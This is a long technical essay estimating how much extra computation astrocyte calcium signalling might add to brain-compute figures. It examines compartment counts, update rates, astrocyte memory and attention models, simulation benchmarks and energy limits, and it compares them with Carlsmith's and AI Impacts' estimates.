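Changing one input at a time ignores that some of the inputs are correlated. The smallest calcium signals also tend to be the fastest, so a model with more compartments is likely to need more updates per second. One compartment per synapse at 100 updates per second would take 5×10^17 to 5×10^18 FLOP/s, or 5 to 50 times the top of the baseline budget.

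Diffusion between compartments can make the amount of computation depend more strongly on compartment size. Halving the width of every compartment gives eight times as many compartments. If diffusion determines the time step, the simplest method of calculating it also requires steps a quarter as long to remain stable, so the total computation rises 32-fold. More stable methods allow longer steps but require more operations per step.

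### Using the neuron's time step

Simulation programs often use one time step for everything, and it has to be short enough for the fastest process. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron model needs a step of about 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second. Updating one compartment per astrocyte at that rate takes 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, 1,000 times as much as at 10 updates per second. The extra updates add almost no information about a calcium rise that lasts for seconds.

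A short time step can easily inflate an estimate. The simulations by Jiang and colleagues used steps of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.2 milliseconds. With one compartment per astrocyte and 50 operations per step, those steps would imply 5×10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s for a human brain. With their solver, which uses roughly 400 operations per step, the range would be 4×10^16 to 8×10^17 FLOP/s. Someone who scaled up the program without checking its time step could conclude that astrocytes need several times the baseline budget, even with only one calcium value per astrocyte.

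To measure how much the calcium equations slowed their program, the team replaced the astrocytes with stand-ins that sent neurons a constant current. With the full equations, the part of the program that updates cells took 81 to 112 percent longer. This figure is useful for planning runs of that program, but it is poor evidence of how much computation slow calcium signals need, because the program updated the astrocytes as often as the neurons.

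A model that gives astrocytes their own slow clock might miss how slow processes interact with fast ones. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, said that the two interact in the brain, and that the usual separation between them comes partly from the limits of experiments and computers.

That is a good reason to let fast and slow parts influence each other, but the model doesn't have to update them equally often. Whenever a spike arrives, a synapse can use the astrocyte's latest value, which adds one multiplication but doesn't require recalculating that value.

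### Counting astrocytes twice

The baseline may already include some of what astrocytes do, because Carlsmith lists interactions with glia among the influences his learning budget has to cover.

Suppose an astrocyte supplies the D-serine that lets a synapse strengthen. Many models use a Hebbian rule, which changes a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on both sides and sometimes an outside signal such as reward. Carlsmith tentatively puts such rules at three to five operations per update. If the D-serine serves as the outside signal, the rule already includes the operation that applies it, so adding another for the astrocyte's effect would count the same step twice.

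Slow memory at a synapse could also be counted twice. A 2016 model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which may help it learn new things without overwriting old ones. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that this takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as storing one number per synapse. Nobody has shown that astrocytes hold any of the slow variables, but if they do, a modeler who has already counted that computation at the synapse should not count it again for the astrocyte.

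We also can't assume that the learning budget covers everything astrocytes do. With 10^14 spikes per second and 10 operations for each, learning takes 10^15 FLOP/s. Sensing and acting would take 2×10^14 FLOP/s, which could fit within that budget, but modeling one compartment per synapse would take at least 5×10^16 FLOP/s, or 50 times the budget. A modeler should remove only calculations that duplicate ones already in the learning budget, which includes no explicit allowance for solving calcium equations several times per second.

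### Comparing a detailed astrocyte with a crude neuron

The largest ratios in the first table compare a very detailed astrocyte with a very simple neuron, because the low end of the baseline budget counts a spike through a synapse as a single addition. If the brain's performance depends on the calcium chemistry in a piece of astrocyte 2 micrometers wide, it would be surprising if none of the chemistry inside neurons mattered too. Considering only neurons, Carlsmith similarly argues that if synapses do complex computation that a model can't simplify, dendrites probably do too.

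A fairer comparison models the astrocyte and the neuron in similar detail. The neuron figures below come from Carlsmith's estimates. The simplest neuron model in the table, called a ReLU, adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s for all neurons | Astrocyte model | FLOP/s for all astrocytes | Astrocytes relative to neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
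| ReLU, updated every 10 ms | 10^13 | Running sum, 10 updates per second | 4×10^11 to 10^12 | 4 to 10% |
| Izhikevich | 1.3×10^15 | 100 compartments, 10 updates per second | 10^15 | About 80% |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2×10^17 | 1,000 compartments, 100 updates per second | 10^17 | About 80% |
| Seven-layer network that imitates a detailed neuron | 2×10^21 | One compartment per synapse, 100 updates per second | 5×10^17 to 5×10^18 | 0.03 to 0.3% |

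Astrocytes don't need more computation than neurons in any of these pairs. The pairings are a matter of judgment, and pairing the Izhikevich neuron with 1,000 fast compartments would make astrocytes need about 80 times as much computation as neurons. But anyone who chose that pairing would have to explain why astrocytes need so much more detail than neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain would require 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. Because this range is so wide, comparing an astrocyte estimate made at one level of detail with a neuron estimate made at another can give almost any ratio.

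Adding detail to both cells could still overstate the total. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100 graphics processor, which has about 2×10^10 transistors, the same as the number of astrocytes assumed here, each able to switch about a billion times per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per switch and get 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, or 200,000 times less, because it takes many transistors to carry out one useful operation. Nobody knows whether groups of astrocyte compartments work together in a similar way, but if they do, counting each one separately would greatly overstate the computation needed to match what they do.

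### Probabilities and minorities

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90 percent chance that 100 compartments per astrocyte are enough, which takes 10^15 FLOP/s. The other 10 percent goes to a finer model that takes 10^17. It is tempting to multiply each figure by its probability and add the results:

0.9 × 10^15 + 0.1 × 10^17 ≈ 1.1×10^16 FLOP/s

A machine with that much spare computing power would have about 11 times as much as it needed in the first case and about a ninth of what it needed in the second. Similarly, if a well is probably 10 meters deep but might be 100, averaging the depths in the same way gives 19 meters of rope, which is more than the shallow well needs but too short for the deep one.

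The computing budget someone needs depends on how sure they want to be that it is enough. In this example, 10^15 FLOP/s is enough with 90 percent confidence, but covering both possibilities takes 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith states his overall conclusions in this form, giving the probability that a given budget is enough. An average is useful for other purposes, such as predicting spending when the buyer will learn how much computing power is needed before choosing a machine.

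Multiplying by the proportion of astrocytes that do something, by contrast, is legitimate. If a tenth of astrocytes release glutamate, a model needs to simulate release in only a tenth of them. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all astrocytes release it, the model needs to simulate release in either all of them or none.

The proportion does seem to be small for glutamate. If Calì's figures of 8 to 24 percent for the hippocampus held across the brain, and the model could ignore calcium in all the other astrocytes, the totals would fall as follows:

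| Case | All astrocytes | 8 to 24% of astrocytes |
|---|---|---|
| One compartment, 10 updates per second | 10^13 | 8×10^11 to 2.4×10^12 |
| 100 compartments, 10 updates per second | 10^15 | 8×10^13 to 2.4×10^14 |
| One compartment per synapse, 10 updates per second | 5×10^16 to 5×10^17 | 4×10^15 to 1.2×10^17 |
| Sensing and acting | 2×10^13 to 2×10^15 | 1.6×10^12 to 4.8×10^14 |

The last two rows assume that the releasing cells cover their proportionate share of synapses.

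With 100 compartments per astrocyte, this would reduce the addition to the best guess from 100 percent to between 8 and 24 percent. One compartment per synapse would still require at least four times the best guess.

Modeling each releasing cell may also take fewer operations. *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS* reports fixed release spots, so a model might need fine compartments only around those spots and a single calcium value for the rest of the cell. This would work only if calcium arriving from elsewhere didn't need fine detail too.

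This reduction is valid only if glutamate release is the only reason to track astrocyte calcium. Astrocytes that release no glutamate may still supply D-serine or ATP, or pass signals through gap junctions to cells that do release it. The experiments on single hippocampal astrocytes suggest that more than a small minority supply D-serine. An estimate of sufficient computing power should therefore include all 2×10^10 astrocytes until there is better evidence about what those that release no glutamate do.

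## Proposals that would make astrocytes far more expensive

The estimates so far assume that calcium in one part of an astrocyte directly affects only the neighboring parts. If every part instead affected every other part in its own way, the number of interactions would grow with the square of the number of parts, and astrocytes could need thousands of times as much computation as neurons. One theory of memory proposes such interactions. Other theories give astrocytes a role in attention or learning that takes much less computation, although it sounds just as demanding.

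### Memories stored inside an astrocyte

The memory theory builds on the Hopfield network, a standard model of how neurons might store memories. Each memory is a pattern of active and inactive neurons, which the network stores by adjusting its synapses. When the neurons start from a damaged version of a pattern, they influence one another until they settle into the stored version. The number of patterns a network can store is roughly proportional to its number of neurons, N. A newer design, the dense associative memory, can store about N³ patterns if each connection joins four neurons, but a real synapse joins only two.

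Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025), in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, propose that astrocytes supply the four-way connections. Their model has N neurons, a synapse for each of the N² pairs, and one astrocyte with a process at every synapse. Calcium in each process follows this rule:

change in calcium = input from its synapse − decay + sum of (coupling × signal from another process)

The sum covers all the processes in the cell, and each coupling is a separate number. A coupling links two processes, and each process sits between two neurons, so each coupling joins four neurons. The model stores memories in these couplings, inside the astrocyte. To store a pattern, it multiplies the pattern's values at the four neurons (+1 for active, −1 for inactive) and adds the product to the coupling.

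A network with N neurons has N² processes and N⁴ couplings. With ten times as many neurons, it has 100 times as many processes and 10,000 times as many couplings, and can store about 1,000 times as many patterns.

Kozachkov and colleagues emphasize that the number of memories per computing unit grows with N, whereas it stays constant in an earlier design that uses extra neurons. But they count only neurons, synapses and processes as units, not the couplings. The full model stores about N³ patterns of N bits each, or N⁴ bits, in N⁴ couplings. An ordinary Hopfield network stores about N² bits in N² synapses. Both store roughly one bit per adjustable parameter, so the astrocyte model's advantage comes from having more parameters.

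MIT News' *Overlooked cells might explain the human brain's huge storage capacity* quotes Maurizio De Pittà of the Krembil Research Institute, who was not involved in the research, as saying that the number of patterns the network could store is in principle "limited only by its size". That is right, but the relevant measure of size is the number of couplings.

### The computation needed for every pair

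Suppose each astrocyte has 50,000 processes, one for each synapse at the high end of the earlier range. If each process receives a signal from every process once per second, the brain's 2×10^10 astrocytes have:

2×10^10 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 5×10^19 interactions per second

Each interaction takes one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 10^20 FLOP/s. That is 1,000 times the top of the baseline budget and 100,000 times the best guess. Updating the couplings 10 times per second would take 10^21 FLOP/s.

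The figure depends on the square of the number of synapses per astrocyte, so it is very sensitive to that number. It is 5×10^17 interactions per second with 5,000 processes per astrocyte, but 8×10^22 with the 2 million synapses often quoted for human astrocytes.

It is also doubtful that an astrocyte could hold so many separate couplings. In the sample of human cortex described earlier, an average astrocyte had about 27,000 synapses in a territory of 190,000 cubic micrometers. Even if each pair of synapses shared one coupling for both directions, the cell would need about 1,900 adjustable pathways per cubic micrometer of its territory, and it fills only part of that space.

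### Why calcium diffusion takes much less

Calcium moves between an astrocyte's processes along its branches. Calcium ions are identical, so once ions from two processes mix in a shared branch, their effects farther along can't depend on which process they came from. A process can affect a distant one only by changing the calcium level in the branches between them.

A program therefore needs to calculate only the exchange between neighbors. If the branches form a tree without loops, 50,000 processes have 49,999 links between them. At four operations per link, updating the whole brain once per second takes about 4×10^15 FLOP/s, 25,000 times less than calculating the exchange between every pair. Adding the points where branches meet would at most roughly double this. Each loop formed by branches that rejoin adds another link, but the total stays far below the number of pairs unless there are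 an enormous number of loops.

Calcium may cross many links between updates. For simple diffusion on a tree, a program can still compute the result with one pass from the tips to the cell body and one back, so the work remains proportional to the number of processes.

A region with 1,000 villages has 499,500 road distances between pairs of villages. If the roads form a tree, the lengths of 999 roads determine all of those distances. Similarly, every process in an astrocyte can affect every other without a separate number for each pair.

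### What the memory theory loses

Restricting couplings to neighbors removes the theory's main advantage. Kozachkov and colleagues estimate that storing K patterns requires about K ÷ N couplings per process. If each process has a fixed number of couplings, the number of patterns grows only in proportion to N, as in an ordinary Hopfield network.

The table applies their rule to an astrocyte with 50,000 processes, which corresponds to about 224 neurons in the model. The pattern counts are rough because the rule leaves out constant factors.

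| Couplings per process | Patterns per astrocyte | Interactions per second in the brain | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the average in a tree | 450 | 2×10^15 | 4×10^15 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 10^17 | 2×10^17 |
| 50,000, one for every process | 11 million | 5×10^19 | 10^20 |

Kozachkov and colleagues note that a version of the theory in which only nearby processes interact would still settle into a stable state, so it could still work as a memory. However, it would store far fewer patterns than the full version.

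Their simulations don't test the large capacity. *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the first simulation, in which the team compressed small photographs to 768 bits each, stored 25 of them and showed four being retrieved. An ordinary Hopfield network with 768 neurons can store roughly 100 random patterns, so storing 25 does not show that the astrocyte adds capacity.

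In the second simulation, the team trained a network of 12,288 neurons to fill in photographs with about 40 percent of their pixels missing. To make this manageable, they gave all the processes that shared a sending neuron the same calcium value, which reduced the number of couplings from 2×10^16 to about 150 million. The network could reconstruct the images without a separate coupling for every pair of processes.

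Even if real astrocytes had all the couplings, a machine might not need to calculate them one by one. Kozachkov and colleagues show that, under their storage rule, a simpler equation for the neurons alone has the same stable states. For each stored pattern, a machine would calculate how closely the neurons' current activity matches the pattern, cube the result, and move the activity toward the pattern by that amount. This takes about 4N operations per pattern, where N is the number of neurons. With 224 neurons and 1,000 patterns, one update takes about 900,000 operations, compared with 5 billion for all the couplings. For the whole brain, at one update per second, the simpler equation would take about 2×10^16 FLOP/s.

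This shortcut doesn't preserve how long the network takes to settle, and it reduces computation less as the number of patterns grows. It also depends on the storage rule, so it might not work for couplings an astrocyte learned another way. But it means that matching the proposed mechanism's performance could take much less computation than the 10^20 FLOP/s needed to copy the mechanism directly.

### An experiment that could reveal separate couplings

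Kozachkov and colleagues suggest blocking the movement of calcium inside astrocytes, which their model predicts would impair recall. The experiment would be worthwhile, but it could not show that each pair of processes has its own coupling, because the block would also disrupt whole-cell calcium rises, which might affect memory through a single shared signal.

A more specific test would use four processes in one astrocyte, with A and B on one side of a shared branch and C and D on the other. An experimenter would stimulate A and measure the total calcium response in C and D, then do the same with B. Under simple diffusion, everything that reaches C or D has to pass through the shared branch, so if A produces twice as large a response in C as in D, B should too, even if B's signal is weaker overall.

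A different ratio would be evidence against simple diffusion, though calcium release along the way could also change the ratio. To support the memory theory, the experimenter would then need to show that learning can strengthen A's effect on C without changing A's effect on D or B's effect on C, and that reversing that one change impairs the memory. Cahill and colleagues' laser method can already stimulate small patches of tissue, but measuring and changing the couplings between individual processes would be much harder.

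### Attention in a transformer

The second proposal concerns the transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. An operation called attention combines information from different tokens according to how relevant they are to one another.

Each token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process one token, the transformer compares its query with every token's key by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. It then takes the exponential of each score and uses it to weight that token's value:

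output = sum of (exp(score) × value) ÷ sum of exp(score)

The division makes the weights add up to 1. Biologists have trouble seeing how neurons could do all this, because it requires information from many tokens that arrived at different times.

Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, propose that an astrocyte does the division. Their network has input neurons, hidden neurons and output neurons, and an astrocyte process surrounds each synapse between a hidden neuron and an output neuron. It works in two phases:

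1. In the writing phase, the tokens arrive one at a time. Hidden neurons respond to each key and output neurons to each value. The synapses between them strengthen according to the product of their activity, which accumulates the information needed for the top half of the formula.
2. Meanwhile, the connections from the hidden neurons to the astrocyte strengthen according to the hidden neurons' activity. This accumulates the information needed for the bottom half.
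3. In the reading phase, the hidden neurons respond to a query. Calcium rises in the astrocyte's processes and then evens out between them. The average is proportional to the bottom half of the formula.
4. The astrocyte divides the strength of each synapse by this average, and the output neurons produce approximately the result that attention would give.

The hidden neurons need a particular response function so that combining their responses to a key and a query approximates the exponential. The approximation improves with more hidden neurons. Kozachkov and colleagues tested it using numbers from two trained transformers, one for language and one for images. They gave the language model 200 words and compared the astrocyte's calcium with the sums the transformer calculated. With enough hidden neurons, the two agreed closely.

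This shows that the proposed circuit can do the arithmetic, but it provides no evidence that a brain contains the circuit, because the researchers built in the required connections.

Several of the biological assumptions are uncertain. The astrocyte has to weaken synapses in inverse proportion to its average calcium, and some signal, perhaps acetylcholine, has to switch the circuit between writing and reading. The connections from neurons to the astrocyte also have to strengthen as each token arrives. Kozachkov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed such changes in less than a second, but suggest that the limits of calcium imaging may explain this.

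Averaging the calcium may be an even bigger problem, because the circuit needs a new average for each query and people can read several words per second. Some astrocyte processes may respond fast enough, but whole-cell calcium rises take seconds. So the circuit would have to average calcium over a small group of processes or work much more slowly than a person reads.

Even if the brain does something like attention, astrocytes may not be involved. Kozachkov and colleagues show that an inhibitory neuron could do the division instead. They consider astrocytes a more natural candidate, partly because researchers disagree about whether this kind of inhibition divides a neuron's input.

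The astrocyte's part takes little computation. Suppose every synapse in the brain belonged to such a circuit, each circuit did three readings per second, and each reading took three operations per synapse (calculating the calcium response, adding it to the average and dividing the synapse's strength). The total would be about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

A program could do the same work with far fewer operations. A circuit with 1,000 hidden neurons and 100 output neurons has 100,000 synapses, which take about 200,000 operations per reading. All of these synapses share one average, which takes about 2,000 operations to calculate. The program can divide the 100 outputs by this average instead of all 100,000 synaptic strengths, so the astrocyte adds only about 1 percent to the operation count.

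The memory model can produce the same behavior. If every coupling between processes equals 1, calcium evens out across the cell and the equations can reproduce attention. The equations still have a term for every pair of processes, but a program needs only one sum and one division to compute the result.

### One astrocyte controlling several synapses

Menesse and colleagues describe astrocytes as having "higher-order" effects, because one astrocyte can make the activity at one synapse affect another. In their model, the synapses affect one another only through the astrocyte's single calcium value, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of synapses rather than the number of possible combinations of synapses.

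Their results suggest that sharing an astrocyte matters. A shared astrocyte controlled runaway activity in their three-neuron ring better than separate ones did, but it also received more input. To test whether stronger signals alone could explain the difference, the team tripled calcium production in the separate astrocytes and halved the threshold for releasing transmitter. Runaway activity became less common, but the output neuron stopped responding to some stimuli it should have followed. In a ring with three separate astrocytes, connecting them through gap junctions changed little.

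In rings of five and 20 neurons, the astrocyte worked best when it covered two synapses, including the one that closed the ring. But all the neurons were excitatory, and the inhibitory neurons in a real circuit might have prevented the runaway activity without an astrocyte. The model's astrocytes were also unusually fast. IP3 decayed with a time constant of 6 milliseconds, over 1,000 times faster than in NEST's default astrocyte model, so slower astrocytes might not control the activity as well.

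The simulations tested how temporary changes in synapses affect a circuit's response. They included no learning task, so they don't show that astrocytes help a brain learn. If a model updates each synapse only when a spike arrives, at a generous 30 operations per spike, this mechanism takes 3×10^14 to 3×10^16 FLOP/s.

### Machine learning inspired by astrocytes

O'Neill and colleagues present two algorithms that do perform learning tasks. The first, δ-MGD, is an alternative to backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks. Backpropagation sends information about errors backward through the network, and researchers have found no convincing way for the brain to do this. Another method is to change the synapses slightly, see whether the overall error rises or falls, and adjust them accordingly. This is slow when the changes are random, so δ-MGD uses a second network, representing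 astrocytes, to choose more useful changes.

In the reported test, a variant of the algorithm trained a network with 550,000 adjustable numbers to sort small photographs into ten categories. It approached the accuracy of standard training, and it learned faster when the researchers updated the astrocyte network more often. However, they used backpropagation to estimate the changes that the astrocyte network was supposed to supply. The test therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that good changes speed up learning, but it doesn't show how astrocytes could find them.

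O'Neill and colleagues recognize other gaps in the biology, including whether an astrocyte's signals depend on the current input and whether one astrocyte can strengthen some synapses while weakening others. The algorithm needs both to be true. To test the second, an experimenter could activate one astrocyte and record from many of its synapses at once, then repeat the test after the animal had learned something that should reverse some of the changes.

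Even if astrocytes did all this, the computation would be modest. The algorithm calculates one suggestion per neuron, then multiplies it by the activity of each neuron that sends signals to that neuron. If each synapse takes four operations (calculating a change, trying it, scaling it by its effect on the error and updating the synapse), one learning step per second takes 4×10^14 to 4×10^15 FLOP/s. Producing the suggestions would add to this, by an amount that depends on how astrocytes did it. The baseline's learning budget could already include some of this work.

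The second algorithm, from *Rhythmic sharing* (Kang and Losert, 2025), makes the strengths of a network's connections rise and fall in slow rhythms. Active connections adjust their timing to match the connections around them. Different inputs produce different degrees of synchrony, so the network can detect without labels that the source of its data has changed.

Kang and Losert tested this on mathematical systems whose behavior depends on one setting. One system switched from lasting chaos to similar-looking chaos that eventually died out. The network's synchrony had clearly changed after about 11 cycles, whereas telling the two kinds of chaos apart by their frequencies would take at least 50 to 100.

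They also trained networks on data that alternated between a chaotic pattern and a regular one. A standard network learned a mixture of the two. The rhythmic network could continue either pattern separately once the researchers fixed its synchrony and timing at suitable values, though it was less accurate than a standard network trained on one pattern alone.

O'Neill and colleagues report a later application to detecting faults and attacks in industrial systems. The scores below combine missed detections and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

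| Data | Without rhythms | With rhythms | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated aircraft engines | 0.676 | 0.831 | 0.956 |
| Water treatment plant | 0.792 | 0.871 | 0.811 |
| Water distribution system | 0.318 | 0.694 | 0.377 |

The rhythms helped in all three cases, and the gain for the water distribution system was very large. But the paper's general claim that astrocyte-inspired algorithms significantly outperform neuron-based ones is too strong, because the previous best method did much better on the engine data. Some of the researchers may also have a financial interest, since the paper mentions a pending patent application and Losert founded a company called Astrocomputing.AI.

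These results are good evidence that slow, shared signals can be useful in machine learning, but weak evidence about astrocytes. The "astrocytes" in the program are variables that connect groups of links, and slow changes in neurons or synapses could play the same role. The algorithm's rhythms are based on research on the cell's internal skeleton, which can squeeze synapses, so evidence for those rhythms would not show that calcium does the same job.

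O'Neill and colleagues also cite a study in which networks performed best with a balanced ratio of artificial astrocytes to neurons, and they say the brain has such a ratio. That argument relies on their inflated count of the brain's astrocytes.

If the brain used rhythmic sharing at every synapse, a model would need to store the timing of each connection's rhythm. Updating a connection's timing and strength might take about 20 operations, including calculating a sine. Since the proposed rhythms last seconds or minutes, one update per second should be enough, which gives 2×10^15 to 2×10^16 FLOP/s.

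## Checking the result against simulations, energy use and earlier estimates

Every total for astrocytes so far comes from multiplying several estimates, so it needs an independent check. The most direct check available is a program that has already simulated large networks of neurons and astrocytes. The brain's energy use and earlier estimates provide less direct checks, and the earlier estimates rely partly on the energy figures.

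### The simulation benchmark

Jiang and colleagues timed their program on a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany. The standard network had 10,000 neurons and 10,000 astrocytes, and each run simulated 10 seconds of activity. Each astrocyte had one calcium value, which the program calculated with the Li-Rinzel equations.

To time the equations, the team compared this network with one that used the stand-ins mentioned earlier, which calculate nothing and send neurons a constant current. They set the current so that neurons fired at almost the same rate in both networks, 4.64 spikes per second with the stand-ins and 4.76 with the real equations, so busier neurons can't explain the difference in running time.

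The team concludes from the 81 to 112 percent increase in the time spent updating cells that astrocytes and neurons take equally long to simulate when there are equal numbers of each. This is a fair summary of the benchmark, but it applies only to astrocytes with a single calcium value that the program updates as often as the neurons. The increase also excludes the time the program spends passing signals between processors, which it had to do with the stand-ins too.

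Another benchmark varied the size of the pool of astrocytes that could send current to each neuron. Each neuron had an average of 400 connections from its pool, so with a pool of 10, they all came from the same few cells. On four nodes (the supercomputer's 128-core computers), the simulation took 61.5 percent longer with a pool of 100 than with a pool of 10, and 65.6 percent longer with a pool of 10,000.

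Communication took up most of the extra time. The program split the network into eight parts that ran in parallel. With a pool of 10, each astrocyte sent current to about 10 neurons, and fewer than 10 percent of astrocytes had to send it to all eight parts. With a pool of 100, every astrocyte had to, and making the pool larger still made little difference.

A program for a real brain could probably avoid much of this. Astrocyte territories overlap little, so the program could keep an astrocyte and most of its neurons on the same processor. It could also send a slowly changing current less often. In any case, sending data involves no arithmetic, so it adds nothing to a FLOP/s estimate. It may matter more to someone building the machine, since the links between processors are already one of the main bottlenecks in simulating mammalian brains.

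### Why running time is not FLOP/s

Multiplying a simulation's running time by the computer's speed can give a badly wrong estimate of the operations it needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a human-scale simulation of the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, on Japan's K supercomputer. The machine could perform 1.13×10^16 FLOP/s and took 578 seconds to simulate one second. Multiplying the two gives 6.5×10^18 operations per simulated second, or 65 times the top of the baseline budget for the whole brain.

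Even a generous count of the arithmetic gives a figure nearly 50 times lower. If each neuron took 1.2 million FLOP/s, as in the Hodgkin-Huxley model, and each synapse received 100 spikes per second at 100 operations per spike, the total would be about 1.4×10^17 FLOP/s. The processors must have spent most of their time on something other than this arithmetic, such as waiting for data.

The astrocyte benchmark has a similar problem. In one version of the network, the neurons fired about 2.5 times as often, yet the simulation took only 7 to 9 percent longer. The baseline budget counts operations per spike, so its figure for synapses would have risen about 2.5-fold. The program evidently spent most of its running time on work it repeats at every time step, whether or not any neurons fire.

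The 81 to 112 percent increase in running time between the two versions of the program is more useful than the running times themselves, because both versions ran on the same machine and much of the waste affects both. The increase still needs adjusting before it can apply to a human brain.

The first adjustment is for the number of cells. Jiang and colleagues chose equal numbers of astrocytes and neurons to represent a heavy but realistic load, and cite astrocyte-to-neuron ratios in mammalian cortex from 1:3 to 1.4:1. The whole human brain has about 2×10^10 astrocytes and 8.6×10^10 neurons, a ratio of roughly 1:4. The second adjustment is for the update rate. NEST updates every 0.1 milliseconds by default, or 10,000 times per second, but slow calcium signals need far fewer updates.

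The table applies both adjustments, assuming that the benchmark used the default step and that running time rises in proportion to the number of updates.

| Case | Extra time, relative to updating the neurons |
|---|---|
| Benchmark, with equal numbers of cells | 81 to 112% |
| Human ratio of astrocytes to neurons | 19 to 26% |
| Human ratio, 10 updates per second | 0.02 to 0.03% |
| Human ratio, 100 compartments, 10 updates per second | 2 to 3% |
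| Human ratio, 1,000 compartments, 100 updates per second | 190 to 260% |

With 4×10^10 astrocytes, every figure below the first row would double.

The last row allows a rough check on the operation counts. Counting operations for the same astrocyte model and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons gave about 80 percent, which is within a factor of about three of the benchmark result, even though the benchmark used a different neuron model. For 100 compartments, the earlier comparison with Izhikevich neurons also gave about 80 percent. The benchmark gives a much smaller share, mainly because its program does far more work on each neuron than Izhikevich's model requires.

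The agreement makes a large error in the operations per update less likely. But every astrocyte in the benchmark had only one compartment, so the comparison doesn't test the number of compartments, which affects the total most.

### What energy use can show

Neurons use most of the brain's energy. Carlsmith cites a 2012 estimate by Zhu and colleagues that the average non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. On that estimate, neurons account for 96 percent of the energy used in the cortex's gray matter and 68 percent in white matter. Lennie estimated a larger share for glia in 2003. He calculated that maintaining the voltage across glial membranes takes 10 percent of the neocortex's energy, while maintaining neurons' voltage and firing spikes takes 54 percent.

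AI Impacts argues that if glia could compute as much as neurons for much less energy, we would expect them to fill most of the brain, but they don't seem to. It would also be surprising if different parts of the brain computed with very different efficiency.

If computation rose in proportion to energy use, astrocytes would add 0.7 percent to the best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 7×10^12, because they use 3 percent as much energy per cell as neurons and are about a quarter as numerous. Lennie's figures would give about 2×10^14 FLOP/s for all glia. Both estimates are well below the 10^15 FLOP/s needed for 100 compartments per astrocyte.

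The mismatch is even clearer for single cells. Modeling an astrocyte with 100 compartments takes 50,000 FLOP/s, while the best guess for the brain is about 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron. If an astrocyte uses 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, these figures imply that it performs about 140 times as many operations per unit of energy. This is some reason to suspect that the brain's performance requires fewer than 100 compartments per astrocyte.

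This is a weak reason, though, because the energy a process uses and the computation needed to model it can be very different. A freshly stirred cup of coffee swirls for a while on almost no energy, but predicting the path of every swirl would take a large computer a long time. Carlsmith makes the same point about detailed models of biology. Predicting only how fast the coffee cools may take a single equation, even though the coffee uses the same energy in both cases.

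Neurons also use much of their energy to send signals over long distances and then pump ions back across their membranes, whereas most astrocyte calcium signals travel only micrometers. AI Impacts considers it possible but unlikely that glia handle most of the information while neurons use a lot of energy to provide special-purpose communication. The 3 percent figure is also an average over all non-neuronal cells, so astrocytes may use more.

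Energy use is better suited to setting an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3×10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts. If each astrocyte uses 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, 2×10^10 astrocytes use about 0.14 watts, enough to erase at most 5×10^19 bits per second.

The most detailed calcium model considered earlier, with one compartment per synapse and 100 updates per second, needs up to 5×10^18 FLOP/s. That would be within the energy limit if each operation erased fewer than 10 bits. A separate coupling between every pair of processes in an astrocyte would need 10^20 FLOP/s, which would exceed the limit even if each operation erased only one bit. This counts somewhat against the memory theory that includes those couplings. But the energy figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and an operation in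 a model need not correspond to an erased bit in the cell.

### Earlier verdicts on glia

Most earlier estimators concluded that glia would add little to the brain's computing power, but they did not reach that conclusion independently. AI Impacts quotes Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and Carlsmith credits AI Impacts with part of the energy argument. Shiller adopts Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, and with it the judgment that glia don't change the total much.

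Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, lists many forms of signaling besides synaptic transmission that an emulation might need to include. It calls their importance uncertain and suggests using early emulations to test whether they matter.

The roadmap argued that slow glial calcium needs less resolution in time than spikes do, and this has held up fairly well. Even for the fast responses found since then, 100 updates per second should be enough, which is a hundredth of the rate at which many programs update neurons. But a low update rate doesn't limit the number of compartments. The roadmap deals with this problem for chemicals that spread through the space between cells. A model can divide the tissue into coarse blocks if a chemical spreads fast and far, but the blocks may have to be nearly as small as the parts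 of neurons if it stays local. The same reasoning applies inside an astrocyte, where a slow signal can still differ from one place to the next.

AI Impacts concluded in 2015 that glia may increase the brain's signaling capacity "by a small factor", and it kept that conclusion when it last updated its page in 2020. Besides energy, it relied on the number of cells and the speed of their signals. The argument from cell numbers has become a little stronger, since astrocytes are only a minority of glia. But it depends on the assumption that a glial cell takes about as much computation as a neuron, which is the question at issue.

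The argument from speed is less convincing. Calcium waves travel about a million times slower than nerve impulses, which would matter a great deal if astrocytes had to send messages across the brain. But a wave moving at 13.8 micrometers per second can reach a synapse 5 micrometers away in about a third of a second. AI Impacts acknowledged that further research might reveal faster signaling between glia, or show that estimates based on calcium's slowness were too low. The fast local responses partly support that caveat, though nobody knows whether behavior depends on them.

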